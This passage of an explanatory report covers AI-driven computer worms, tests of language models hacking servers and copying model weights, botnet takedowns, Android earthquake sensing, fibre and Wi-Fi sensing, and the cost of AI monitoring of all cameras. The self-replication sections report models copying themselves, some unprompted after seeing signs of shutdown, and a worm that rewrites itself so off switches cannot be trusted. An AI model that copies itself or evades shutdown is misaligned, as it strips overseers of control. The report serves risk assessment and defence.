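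The worm rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts, so a developer who builds an off switch into such a program cannot count on the switch remaining there. The team had expected that a program with full control of a machine could disable any safeguard on it, and therefore placed all the barriers outside the simulated machines.

### Two earlier tests of models that copy models

A month before the Toronto paper, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published a simpler test with larger models. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told each model to break into a server, copy a model's weights to it, and start the copy. The rise from 6% to 81% that Live Science reported comes from this work. The appendix shows where the three Claude models failed:

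| Number of runs | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model did not refuse | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took full control of the server | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the copy | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Copy answered a question | 2 | 6 | 29 |

All three models broke in almost every time because the servers were deliberately easy targets. The improvement was entirely in the next steps, moving a very large file and getting complicated software to run. The rise is therefore evidence of rapid progress at installation, also the main focus of the television-box study, but provides little evidence about hacking ability.

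Because Anthropic keeps the Claude models' weights private, the models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open Chinese model, instead of their own. The Qwen weights take up about 119 GB. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate leaves out four runs in which it refused the task. With those included, it succeeded in 29 of 40 runs, or 72.5%.

Some smaller open models did copy their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one data-centre processor, succeeded in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. In a longer test, the researchers started it once on a machine in Canada. Copies then took over servers in the United States, Finland and India, one after the other, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had rented all the servers and arranged for each copy to find the next server.

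Longer chains were less reliable. Qwen3.5-122B had a success rate of 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Each step started from a copy that already worked, so at those rates about one chain in a thousand would complete all three without a retry. The model also refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third step. Such refusals would slow a careless criminal, but a competent one can retrain an open model to stop refusing.

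In the oldest of the three studies, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 models access to a second machine and told them to copy themselves to it, so the models did not have to break in. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded seven times. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters. All 32 models date from May 2024 to January 2025, so the result is a low estimate of what open models can do at the end of 2026.

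Whether a model would copy itself unprompted is less clear. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a model working on an unrelated task found signs of an impending shutdown and copied itself without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute, cited by Air and colleagues, saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though models' measured ability to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. During tests in 2026, some models reached real systems outside the test environment.

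A criminal can download an open model, but a leading company's model acting on its own would first have to get its weights out of the company and then find hardware powerful enough to run them. Papernot says in the eNCA interview that his worm replicates by itself but that a person has to launch it.

### What outside experts disputed

Few of the outside experts doubted the results, but several thought the danger less new or less immediate than it sounded. In Live Science, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, described the Palisade test as a series of standard intrusion steps and noted that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine where people work with AI. An accountant's office would notice a 119 GB transfer, but an AI company, which is where the suitable processors are, might not.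 In the Toronto design, only the neurons need the weights, so capturing a limb takes far less traffic.

Trevor Horwitz, head of security at the vendor TrustNet, told TechTarget that worms have a harder time spreading through real company networks than in a laboratory, because real networks have old systems and inconsistent settings. Mike Wilkes, head of security at the vendor Aikido, worries about those old systems and exceptions because known weaknesses survive there. Horwitz's argument applies more to a fixed program than to one that adapts to each machine.

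A more serious objection, which Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* notes, is that modern security software could detect the worm's failed attempts, and 56% of its attempts failed. Better models will fail less often, however. The laboratory also had no defenders watching, so nobody knows how far the worm would have spread before someone noticed.

### What criminals already control

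The average Toronto run ended with twenty infected machines. Criminals have taken over millions, and they did it without language models.

The BadBox 2.0 botnet consisted mainly of cheap Android television boxes, along with some tablets and projectors. In March 2025 the security company HUMAN counted more than a million infected devices. In July Google put the number above ten million when it sued the unnamed operators in a New York court. Many boxes already had the malicious software on them when they were sold, and others got it through apps during set-up. The operators used the devices to click on advertisements that nobody saw, and rented out the owners' home connections so that other criminals' traffic appeared to come from an ordinary household.

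Kimwolf, the botnet behind the two-million figure in the previous section, grew in late 2025, also mostly on television boxes. Its operators rented out connections too, and used the devices to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. Aisuru, a related botnet made up largely of routers, cameras and video recorders, did the same. Late in 2025 the network company Cloudflare measured a 35-second attack by the two botnets at 31.4 terabits a second, then a record. That capacity would carry live video from 31 million cameras at a megabit a second each.

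None of these operators showed much interest in video. Mirai, the botnet that made hijacked household devices famous in 2016, contained hundreds of thousands of cameras and recorders, which its creators used to knock websites offline. They had no way to extract information from the video and no one to sell it to. Intelligence services do want video, as the use of Tehran's traffic cameras before the killing of Ali Khamenei showed.

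Botnets of this kind usually receive commands from a few control servers, and defenders target those servers. HUMAN, Google and their partners disrupted BadBox 2.0 by taking over some of the internet addresses that the boxes contacted for instructions, which cut off about half a million devices. The malware remained on the boxes, so in June 2025 the FBI advised owners to disconnect any that behaved suspiciously.

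Kimwolf was harder to disrupt. In December 2025, unknown opponents took its control addresses offline at least three times, and its operators moved the address to a public blockchain, where no company could delete it. The network operator Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 control servers used by Kimwolf and Aisuru. In January 2026, Google disrupted IPIDEA, a service that sold access to home connections and had helped Kimwolf spread. In March, American, Canadian and German authorities seized servers and addresses behind Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets. The four botnets had together infected more than three million devices.

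### Whether anyone can stop a system with no centre

Guan and colleagues write that their worm has no single point of control that anyone could take offline, and Air and colleagues warn that replicating agents would have no single off switch. If they are right, the method that worked against Kimwolf would fail against such systems. But defenders have already faced networks without a central server.

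The GameOver Zeus botnet infected between half a million and a million computers, which shared the addresses of other infected machines. In 2014 the FBI and its partners sent them false addresses until they communicated only with servers that the authorities controlled. Mozi, a similar network of routers and video recorders, went silent in August 2023 after somebody sent it a command to shut down. The security company ESET found that the command was signed with the creators' private key, and suspected that either the creators or the Chinese police had sent it. Both networks could be disabled even though neither had a central computer, because Mozi's devices accepted commands signed with that key and the GameOver Zeus computers accepted addresses from one another.

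A worm that receives no commands has no such key. Slammer was one, and network operators contained it within about a day by blocking its traffic, which all looked alike. An AI worm's traffic could vary much more.

Cutting a worm off from its operators does not remove it from the infected machines. From 2009, an alliance of companies and researchers kept the operators of the Conficker worm from using the addresses it contacted for orders. This made the worm nearly useless to them, but Hadi Asghari and colleagues found that about a million machines still carried it six years later. A worm that makes its own decisions would remain dangerous on those machines even without orders, provided that they could still reach a model.

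That condition is the Toronto worm's main weakness. The worm could not survive the loss of every machine with a model, although Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of the captured machines would leave it alive. Only five of the 33 machines in the test served as graphics hosts, and the share would be far lower on most real networks. These machines are expensive to buy and run and belong mostly to organisations, so their owners have reason to notice when a stranger is using them. Defenders could concentrate on these machines first and deal with the rest later.

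This advantage may not last. Air and colleagues point out that Qwen3.6-27B is already small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards, which are in homes where nobody monitors them. If a capable model ran on ordinary phones and laptops, nearly every limb could become a neuron, and defenders would no longer have a small group of machines to protect.

### Defences that slow a worm down

Defenders can make a worm die out without perfect security if they keep each copy from producing more than one new copy on average. In The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), Papernot said, "You have to have a perfectly secure system to defend against this". That may be true for a single company that wants to keep out every intruder.

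On their website, Guan and colleagues say that even basic segmentation, which divides a network so that each machine can reach only the few others it needs, would have substantially limited the worm. They also recommend checking identity at every request, so that neighbouring machines do not automatically accept requests from a captured one. Neither measure depends on knowing how the worm will get in, so both are better defences against an adaptive worm than waiting for the next software update.

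The worm took five days to spread through half the network, which the researchers regard as useful time for defenders. But Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before a company detects an intruder, so a typical company would find the worm after it had taken most of what it could. The ten-day figure covers human intruders who try to stay hidden, and the Toronto worm did not hide, so a company with decent monitoring would probably find it sooner.

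AI's ability to find weaknesses can also help people fix them, says David Lie, a Toronto professor who gave feedback on the paper, in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026). This favours companies with staff to act on the findings. A television box whose maker no longer issues updates stays vulnerable even if AI finds the fault.

It is less clear which policies would help. Papernot told eNCA that developers should first test new models without an internet connection, that an international body should set standards for training and containing them, and that reporting security incidents should be compulsory. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports that its experts disagreed about which rules for releasing models would reduce the risk most, and describes all its estimates as highly uncertain. The case for compulsory reporting is the clearest,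 because it would supply some of the missing evidence. Limits on release can affect only future models, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Homes will be the hardest to defend. Guan and colleagues call their test network a worst case for an office, but it closely resembles an ordinary home network. The television, camera and laptop usually share one network, nobody watches the traffic, and updates arrive late. The owner can put the cheap devices on the router's guest network, which often stops them from reaching the laptop. This doesn't fix a device that was infected at the factory, which is a problem for the shops and websites that sell it to address.

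## Android phones as a worldwide earthquake sensor

Google runs a larger network of household devices than any botnet operator, without having to break into them. Its Android Earthquake Alerts system detects earthquakes with the motion sensors in ordinary phones, then warns people through the same phones. *Got an Android phone?* (Nield, 2026) repeats Google's figure of more than 2.5 billion phones with the system in place. It is probably the closest existing system to full-world sensing, although it detects only earthquakes.

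Google launched the system in New Zealand and Greece in April 2021 and had extended it to 98 countries by the end of 2023. In October 2026 it extended the system to more than 200 countries and regions, according to *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* (Kerns, 2026).

### From one shaking phone to an alert

Every smartphone contains an accelerometer, a motion sensor used to rotate the screen, which can also detect earthquakes. An earthquake sends out P-waves, which travel at about 6 kilometres a second and usually do little damage, and more destructive S-waves, which travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second. Internet messages travel far faster than either, so phones near the source can trigger warnings for people farther away before the S-waves arrive.

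*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system detects earthquakes. When a phone is plugged in and lying still, it reports to Google that it is available, and a program on the phone watches the accelerometer for a sudden jump. When the program finds one, the phone sends Google's server a recording of the shaking and the phone's approximate location. A passing lorry can also cause a jump, so one phone's signal is weak evidence of an earthquake. The server therefore looks for a starting point and time that would explain the signals from many phones, since phones near an earthquake shake before distant ones. If the match is good enough, the server declares an earthquake, estimates its magnitude, and calculates how far away people will feel it.

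In April 2025 a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, west of Istanbul. The P-wave took about four seconds to reach the nearest phones, 23 kilometres away. The server declared an earthquake 5.3 seconds after it began, by which time a few hundred phones had responded. Within 30 kilometres of the epicentre, 560 phones detected the shaking, while the Turkish authorities had two seismic stations there.

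The server first estimated a magnitude of 4.8, so it alerted phones within 70 kilometres. As the waves reached more phones, the estimate rose to 6.0 and the alert radius grew to 365 kilometres within 17 seconds of the start. More than 16 million phones in four countries received an alert.

The server sends alerts only for earthquakes it estimates at magnitude 4.5 or above. Where it predicts weak shaking, people get a "Be Aware" alert, an ordinary notification. Where it predicts moderate or stronger shaking, they get a "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen and sounds an alarm even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb. According to the Alaska Earthquake Center, people very close to the epicentre get little or no warning from any earthquake early-warning system. The S-wave reaches a town 20 kilometres away in about six seconds, roughly when the first alert goes out, and a town 100 kilometres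 away more than twenty seconds after that.

### Results so far

Stogaitis (2025), an engineer at Google, reports in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that by July 2025 the system had detected over 18,000 earthquakes and sent 790 million alerts for about 2,000 of them. By October 2026 it had sent more than a billion alerts. Stogaitis also estimates that the number of people with access to any earthquake early warning rose from 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion, mostly because of Android.

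*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the main scientific account of the system. It covers the first three years and reports an average of 312 earthquakes detected a month. According to Live Science, the system had issued alerts for 1,279 events by March 2024, and only three were false. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and an unrelated mass notification caused the third by making many phones vibrate at once.

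The false-alarm rate of three in 1,279 is very low, but it doesn't include real earthquakes that the system missed or judged too weak.

Google also asked users what they had experienced. More than 1.5 million replied, and 85% of them had felt shaking. The alert reached 36% before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards, so for about half of them it came too late to be a warning. The survey was voluntary, and people in collapsed buildings presumably did not answer it.

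More direct evidence came from Venezuela, where two strong earthquakes struck in June 2026. By Google's count, the system alerted 11.4 million people. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mousavi describes videos in which the alert sounds 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking starts. The death toll still passed 900 within two days, according to Geo News' *How some Venezuelans' smartphones warned of quake* (2026).

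### The failure in Turkey

On 6 February 2023, at 4:17 in the morning, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey. A second large earthquake followed later that day, and together they killed more than 55,000 people. Google's alert system was running, but it estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases over twenty thousand times as much energy as one of 4.9. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reported that Google could have sent its highest alert to ten million people, with up to 35 seconds' warning, but sent only 469 of these alerts. Half a million others received the lower alert, which would not have woken anyone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb.

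The server uses magnitude to decide whom to warn, so an estimate that is too low makes the alert area too small. In the Marmara earthquake two years later, the first estimate, 4.8, produced no Take Action area.

The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* gives the three causes that Google found. The software analysed too short a stretch of shaking to capture the earthquake's full strength. Too many phones supplied unreliable readings, for example because someone had moved or dropped them. The weaker alerts also made phones vibrate, which disturbed their measurements. This last problem affects any system that senses and acts through the same devices. It also caused one of the three false alerts, and Mousavi and colleagues suspect that something similar happened after the Marmara earthquake, when millions of people picked up their phones and the system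 underestimated an aftershock.

Large earthquakes are hard for every warning system because it must first estimate the magnitude while the fault is still breaking. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* describes simulations of the same disaster with a method that uses conventional seismometers. That method also underestimated the magnitude, but its early estimates were around magnitude 7, high enough to alert a large area.

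When Google corrected its software and reran it on the first earthquake, the system generated ten million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. The result is encouraging, but engineers can usually fix software for a failure they have studied. The later earthquake in the Sea of Marmara was a better test, and the result was mixed. Mousavi and colleagues calculate that 90% of the people in the shaken region could have received a timely Be Aware alert, with a median warning of 56 seconds. But about eight million people experienced moderate or stronger shaking, and only 1% of them were in the area that got Take Action, where it arrived 7 to 18 seconds late. The final magnitude estimate was only slightly too low, yet most of the Take Action area was sea. The earthquake happened at lunchtime, and at night most people would have slept through the alerts they got.

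Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system "performed well" in Turkey, but took more than two years to publish the figures. Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the north-western United States, worries that some governments may decide not to build their own systems because Google has one.

### Why sensing earthquakes is cheap

Edge processing lets Google avoid the volume of data that Hewlett-Packard's trillion sensors would have produced. A phone reports that it is available and then sends no recordings until something shakes it. If 2.5 billion phones each streamed 6 kilobits a second, as Hewlett-Packard's sensors were meant to, Google would continuously receive 15,000 gigabits a second. At the same rate per phone, the about 66,000 phones that supplied the data for the Marmara earthquake would have sent a total of 0.4 gigabits a second, and only for a short time.

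Google also did not have to pay for the sensors or their electricity, because the phones' owners had already bought them and keep them charged. However, coverage is poor where few people live, and the phones can detect only what Google chose in advance. If a phone discards everything except sudden jolts, its data cannot later help answer other questions, such as who came home at midnight.

A camera that transmitted only when it recognised a face on a list would add just as little network traffic, but each device would cost more because recognising a face takes much more computing than detecting a jolt.

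### Cables and routers that detect people

Telecom cables can also work as sensors. In distributed acoustic sensing, a device attached to one end of an optical fibre sends pulses of laser light down it, and tiny imperfections in the glass reflect a little of the light. When a vibration stretches or squeezes the fibre, the reflection from that point changes slightly. The time the reflection takes to return shows where the vibration was. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass, so a reflection from ten kilometres away returns after a ten-thousandth of a second. One cable therefore works like thousands of sensors in a row. The fibre can be a spare one that a telecom company laid years ago.

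*Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (Dalgleish, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers have used the method to monitor pipelines, follow whales and ships, and detect earthquakes and avalanches. In England it has located more than a hundred water leaks. It can also detect people's movements. Junzhu Shen and Tieyuan Zhu of Pennsylvania State University found that a cable under their campus registered the drop in footsteps and traffic when the pandemic emptied the campus in 2020. A cable can show that somebody walked past, but identifying them would normally require another source, such as a camera or a phone.

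Unlike the phones, a cable produces an enormous amount of raw data. Fifty kilometres of fibre can generate 85 terabytes a day, or nearly 8 gigabits a second, about as much as 8,000 video cameras streaming at a megabit a second each. Covering a country this way would be practical only if computers at the end of each cable discarded most of the data.

Dalgleish and colleagues, who are studying a cable between Southampton and London, asked 48 people living near it what the research should look into. The panel met three times in May and June 2025, and the report came out in October 2026. The members' discussions show which uses they were comfortable with, although nobody asked them to approve or reject particular ones. Most liked the idea of protecting wildlife and the environment. Some called monitoring traffic and pipes the least invasive use, though others saw little point because cameras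 and apps already do this. Surveillance and military uses worried them most. One member imagined a company selling records of people's supermarket trips and noted that "you wouldn't even need to carry a phone". Another thought a burglar could use the data to learn when a street was empty.

Each member cast a final vote for one research question. Nineteen chose questions about regulation, ownership or cost, and ten chose the environment. Only four chose surveillance, although members had expressed worries about it. The researchers suspect that some members thought voting for a topic meant supporting its development. Several wanted rules in place before anyone used the technology widely.

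Wi-Fi can detect people indoors. A router's signal reaches a laptop partly by bouncing off walls, furniture and bodies, so it changes when somebody moves. Wi-Fi equipment already measures these changes to keep the connection fast. In 2013, Fadel Adib and Dina Katabi at MIT built a device that used Wi-Fi signals to detect people moving behind a wall and estimate how many there were. In 2022, Jiaqi Geng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used the signals between ordinary routers to reconstruct the body positions of several people in a room, though their software was less accurate in rooms it had not been trained on.

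Wi-Fi can also identify people. In 2025 Julian Todt and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology recorded 197 volunteers walking through Wi-Fi signals and could tell them apart almost without error. The volunteers did not need to carry a device, and the method used unencrypted messages that Wi-Fi devices send to their router. It works only on people whose walk the software has already learned, which could include regular visitors. The American internet provider Comcast already offers motion detection through its routers. Customers have to switch it on, and the terms allow Comcast to give the data to the police.

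### What separates the earthquake system from surveillance

The phones in Google's earthquake detection system send little that would help anyone track their owners. 9to5Google (2021) reported that the location was accurate only to the city, without a postcode or street, and Mousavi calls it anonymised and very approximate. The messages still contain some personal information, because a phone that reports when it is plugged in and stationary could show roughly when its owner goes to bed and gets up. If such reports were linked to a name and kept for months, they would begin to form a pattern of life, a record of someone's routine movements and contacts.

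Google designed the system not to link the data to a name. The phone can usually determine its position to within a few metres, and software makes the location less precise before sending it. Google could change that software to send the exact position. It could also change how long it keeps the data, and outsiders would not see the change. Mousavi and colleagues used the recordings from the Marmara earthquake in a later study, so Google keeps at least some of them after the alert. It does not publish the phone records, citing users' privacy. This keeps users' data from outsiders, who therefore cannot check what the records contain.

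Consent is weaker still. Detection is part of Google Play Services, the core software on most Android phones, and is on by default, as Stogaitis explains in *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes* (Dumé, 2025). Users can turn the alerts off, but his own article does not say whether their phones then stop sensing. It is possible to ask people first. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024) describes Earthquake Network, an app that also works worldwide but that people install deliberately. It gave up to 58 seconds' warning in the 2023 earthquake that Google's system underestimated. However, it has far fewer users, and Google's system reaches billions of phones mainly because it is on by default. People who live above a cable or next door to a router have even less choice, because they have no setting to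 change.

An update could also change the system's purpose. Google has already altered the detection software several times, and most owners probably never noticed. If phones began streaming all their sensor data, batteries would drain faster and researchers who monitor phone traffic would soon see it. It would be much harder to spot an update that only made phones look for a different pattern of movement and send a few kilobytes when they found one, because processing the data on the phone keeps battery and network use low.

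Laws in some countries limit how companies may use location data, which makes such a change riskier for Google but no harder technically. Phones accept these updates only with Google's cryptographic signature, which stops most criminals but not Google or a government that can compel Google to sign.

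## What it would take to watch every connected camera

A phone in Google's earthquake network sends almost nothing until it shakes. A camera sends far more data, and a model has to analyze the images before anyone can use them. A rough worldwide estimate needs only the number of cameras, the amount of data each one sends, how often a model analyzes its images, and how much computing each analysis takes.

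### How many cameras there are

About 1.2 billion cameras are connected to the internet, according to an October 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*. SecurityLab's Russian-language *Хакеры взломали камеру на курятнике* (2026) attributes the figure to the consultancy S-RM. The figure covers home security systems, video doorbells, outdoor recorders and baby monitors.

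Market researchers usually estimate the number of cameras from sales rather than counting them one by one. IHS Markit's *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report* (2019), for example, draws on yearly shipments since 2004. Researchers must also assume how long cameras last. If sales are steady, assuming ten years instead of seven raises the total by more than 40%. IHS Markit also included analogue cameras, which send their picture down a cable to a recorder that may not be online.

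Other totals differ, partly because they cover different things. ASIS International's *The Rise of the Surveillance State* cites an older count of 770 million cameras, 54% of them in China. Comparitech's *The world's most surveilled cities* now puts the total at one billion, with 700 million in China, but warns that estimates vary dramatically. ABI Research's *New Advancements in AI and Edge Computing Energize Commercial Video Surveillance Market* (2023) forecast that the number of surveillance cameras would not reach 1.2 billion until 2030.

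Figures for single cities are even less reliable. Comparitech gives every Chinese city the national average of 494 cameras per 1,000 people, so its numbers for Shanghai and Beijing are estimates based on population. Outside China it ranks Hyderabad first, while a NeoMam Studios ranking reported in PetaPixel's *These Cities Have the Most Surveillance Cameras in The World* (2025) puts Washington, D.C. first worldwide. The rankings depend heavily on which private cameras the researchers include. Bangalore overtook Delhi in Comparitech's list partly because the city's police had mapped more than 535,000 public and private cameras, most of which presumably existed before the mapping.

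The worldwide totals differ by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs. None of them includes the billions of cameras in phones.

### Sending all the video

If each camera sends 2 megabits a second, a typical rate for compressed high-definition video, 1.2 billion cameras would together send 2.4 petabits (2.4 million gigabits) a second. That is less than half of what Hewlett-Packard's trillion sensors would have produced. Over a day, the cameras would send 26 exabytes, or 26 billion gigabytes.

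The world's internet users generated about 24 exabytes of traffic a day in 2025, based on the yearly totals in *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) by the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. A forecast by the equipment maker Nokia, reported in Telecompaper's *Nokia forecasts four-fold rise in global network traffic in next decade*, implies about 31 exabytes a day in 2026. Streaming every camera would therefore nearly double the world's traffic.

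Sending all the video to one country would be harder. Brodsky (2026), in *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*, puts the capacity of all international internet links at 2,259 terabits a second. The cameras would need 2,400, so some of the video would be lost even if they used every link.

That total leaves out much of what the largest companies carry on their own private networks. TeleGeography's *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps* (2025) uses a wider measure that includes them. By that measure, the cameras would need a little over a third of the bandwidth in use. Content and cloud companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon accounted for almost three quarters of international demand in 2024. A company with data centres on every continent could also analyse most of the video near where it was recorded and send only the results abroad.

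### Having a model look at it

If a model processes one image from each camera every ten seconds, each camera supplies 8,640 images a day, and all the cameras together supply about 10 trillion. Assuming 250 tokens per image, that is 2.6 quadrillion tokens a day. Google's Gemini models have used 258 tokens for a small image, up to 384 pixels on each side.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's service for outside developers processes nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. The cameras would need 56 times as much. The developer traffic had grown by 40% in three months. At that rate, which is unlikely to last, it would reach the cameras' volume in three years.

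In 2025, Google charged 10 cents per million input tokens and 40 cents per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then its cheapest current model that accepted images. At those prices, reading the images would cost $259 million a day, and writing a ten-token description of each one would add $41 million. The total is about $110 billion a year, roughly what the United States spent on all its intelligence agencies in 2024.

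An owner of data centres would pay much less than the list price. A model that uses 4 billion parameters per token needs about 8 billion operations for each one. If an H100 processor sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, watching every camera would take 600,000 of them. At $2.50 an hour each, renting them would cost $13 billion a year. The work would occupy 3% or 4% of the data-centre processors in Guan and colleagues' estimate of Nvidia's shipments. A large state or one of the biggest technology companies could afford this. Both cost estimates are far below 1% of world output, the limit that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave for the cost of having everyone wear a camera.

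But the money would buy only a crude description. At a distance of ten metres, a camera with a 90-degree view covers a scene 20 metres wide, so an image 384 pixels across has about 19 pixels per metre. The international standard for video surveillance recommends 25 pixels per metre to detect that a person is there and 250 to identify a stranger. Even the full image from an ordinary high-definition camera, 1,920 pixels wide, reaches 250 pixels per metre only within about four metres. The system could tell from most of its images that an adult was walking left, but it could identify the person in rather few of them.

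### Sending less and watching fewer places

The model in this estimate processes one image from each camera every ten seconds, so the cameras don't need to send continuous video. A small compressed image takes perhaps 50 kilobytes. With edge processing, a camera could instead send a line of text, say 100 bytes or ten tokens, and a central model would read only that. The table also includes estimates for a system that watches one camera in a hundred.

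| What the system receives | Terabits a second | Tokens a day | Cost of reading them, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous video from every camera | 2,400 | 2.6 quadrillion | $259 million |
| An image every ten seconds from every camera | 48 | 2.6 quadrillion | $259 million |
| A line of text every ten seconds from every camera | 0.1 | 100 trillion | $10 million |
| Continuous video from one camera in a hundred | 24 | 26 trillion | $2.6 million |
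| A line of text every ten seconds from one camera in a hundred | 0.001 | 1 trillion | $0.1 million |

Edge processing changes the transmission figure most, cutting it by a factor of 25,000. Text from every camera on Earth would total 96 gigabits a second, which would almost fill one 100-gigabit port, the size that Brodsky says most network operators now require. In the table, the choice of cameras affects the cost of analysis most. The interval between images matters nearly as much, since looking every second instead of every ten seconds multiplies the cost by ten. The number of cameras, which is disputed, has the least effect.

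Text also takes up far less storage. A day of video from every camera would fill 864,000 hard disks of 30 terabytes each, while a day of text would fill 35. A system that stored only text could still work out the routines of anyone it could recognise, but it could not later recover details missing from the text.

The cost of reading the text does not include the analysis inside the camera. If a suitable chip adds $20 to the price of a camera, equipping every camera would cost $24 billion. Buyers would pay most of that as they replaced old models. Most manufacturers already sold cameras with some AI in 2023, according to ABI Research.

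Intelligence services already choose their cameras carefully, because a few well-placed ones are more useful to them than vast numbers of others. In Censys' *Inside Russia's Camera-Hacking Espionage Campaign*, security services describe Russian hackers using cameras to track military transport routes and weapon deliveries to Ukraine, and sorting the images with recognition software. A poultry farmer in northern Israel found in 2026 that his camera's menu had switched to Arabic. According to SecurityLab, the intruders were interested in the camera because it showed Israeli forces moving near the Lebanese border. The Jerusalem Post reports that Iranian operatives gained access to a street camera overlooking the Weizmann Institute shortly before a missile hit the institute in 2025.

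### Delays and gaps

Distance limits how quickly the system can respond, whatever its budget. A signal takes 100 milliseconds to travel through 20,000 kilometres of optical fibre, halfway round the Earth. Sending an image from a camera that far away and getting an answer back would therefore take at least 200 milliseconds, plus the time the model needs. In 200 milliseconds a pedestrian walks about 30 centimetres and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels nearly three metres. That delay is too long for steering the car from such a distance, but it hardly matters for following it.

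The ten-second interval leaves a much larger gap. The same car travels 140 metres between two images and may pass a camera without appearing in either. A pedestrian walks 14 metres in that time. To capture everyone who passes, the camera needs software that detects movement and triggers the recording.

### Understanding long video and several cameras

Models can describe a single image well, but they are worse at answering questions that depend on something that happened forty minutes earlier or in front of another camera. LVBench tests models on videos that last over an hour on average. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nearly 80% of the benchmark's questions correctly, while people had answered 94% correctly.

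Questions that involve several videos were harder. In MVU-Eval, a 2025 benchmark with 1,824 such questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 58% correctly. CVBench, from the same year, includes questions about how events in one video caused events in another. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 60% of those right and people got 91%. Newer models would probably do considerably better. But people chose the clips in these benchmarks because something happens in them, and most security cameras show scenes where nothing happens for hours, such as an empty car park.

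Following a person across cameras requires re-identification, which means recognising that pictures from different cameras show the same person. The software turns each picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same person. It then ranks the stored pictures by how close their numbers are to those of the target's picture.

The best systems rank the right person first about 96% of the time on Market-1501, an older test with six cameras outside a supermarket at a Chinese university. A 2025 competition, AG-VPReID, was closer to what a worldwide system would face, with footage of 3,027 people from drones, fixed cameras and wearable cameras. The winning team matched people seen from a drone to pictures taken on the ground 72% of the time. Accuracy also drops sharply when people change clothes, because clothing is much of what the software compares.

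Even the 96% result would not hold across a city, because the supermarket test has only 750 people to choose from. If look-alikes cause all the errors, each stranger has about a 1-in-19,000 chance of resembling the target more than the target's own picture does. In a city of a million people, that would average about fifty strangers, with far fewer for a clear picture than for a blurred one.

A system can avoid most of these errors by searching only where the person could be. Someone who left one camera's view thirty seconds ago can have reached only a few others, which together show perhaps a few dozen people. This search requires synchronized clocks and a map of the cameras. Errors also accumulate along a route. If each handover from one camera to the next succeeds 96% of the time, the system follows a person correctly through twenty handovers only 44% of the time.

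### False alarms over a billion cameras

At 10 trillion images a day, an error rate of one in a million produces 10 million errors a day. How much this matters depends on how rare the target is.

London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts among about three million faces that its live facial recognition cameras scanned in the year to September 2025. That is a very good result, but officers had set up the cameras for this purpose. A worldwide system would scan a trillion faces a day if one image in ten showed a usable face. At the same error rate, it would raise 3.3 million false alerts a day. If it were looking for 1,000 people, and each appeared in 100 usable images a day, it would also raise 100,000 correct alerts, so only about 3% of its alerts would be right.

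Many real cameras hang too high or face the sun, so the false-match rate would probably be higher. Requiring two matches in a row has limited benefit, because a man who resembles a suspect in one image usually still resembles him in the next. The same people would therefore set off false alarms repeatedly.

Checking 3.4 million alarms a day at thirty seconds each would take about 3,500 people working eight-hour days, which a large state could easily employ. A stronger model could also recheck the alarms. At 10,000 tokens per alarm, it would use 34 billion tokens a day, about what Google's developer service handles in one minute. Rechecking would remove avoidable mistakes, but no model can recover a face from three pixels. The harm from the remaining false alarms depends on whether whoever controls the system questions the people flagged, arrests them or does something worse.

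### What money does not solve

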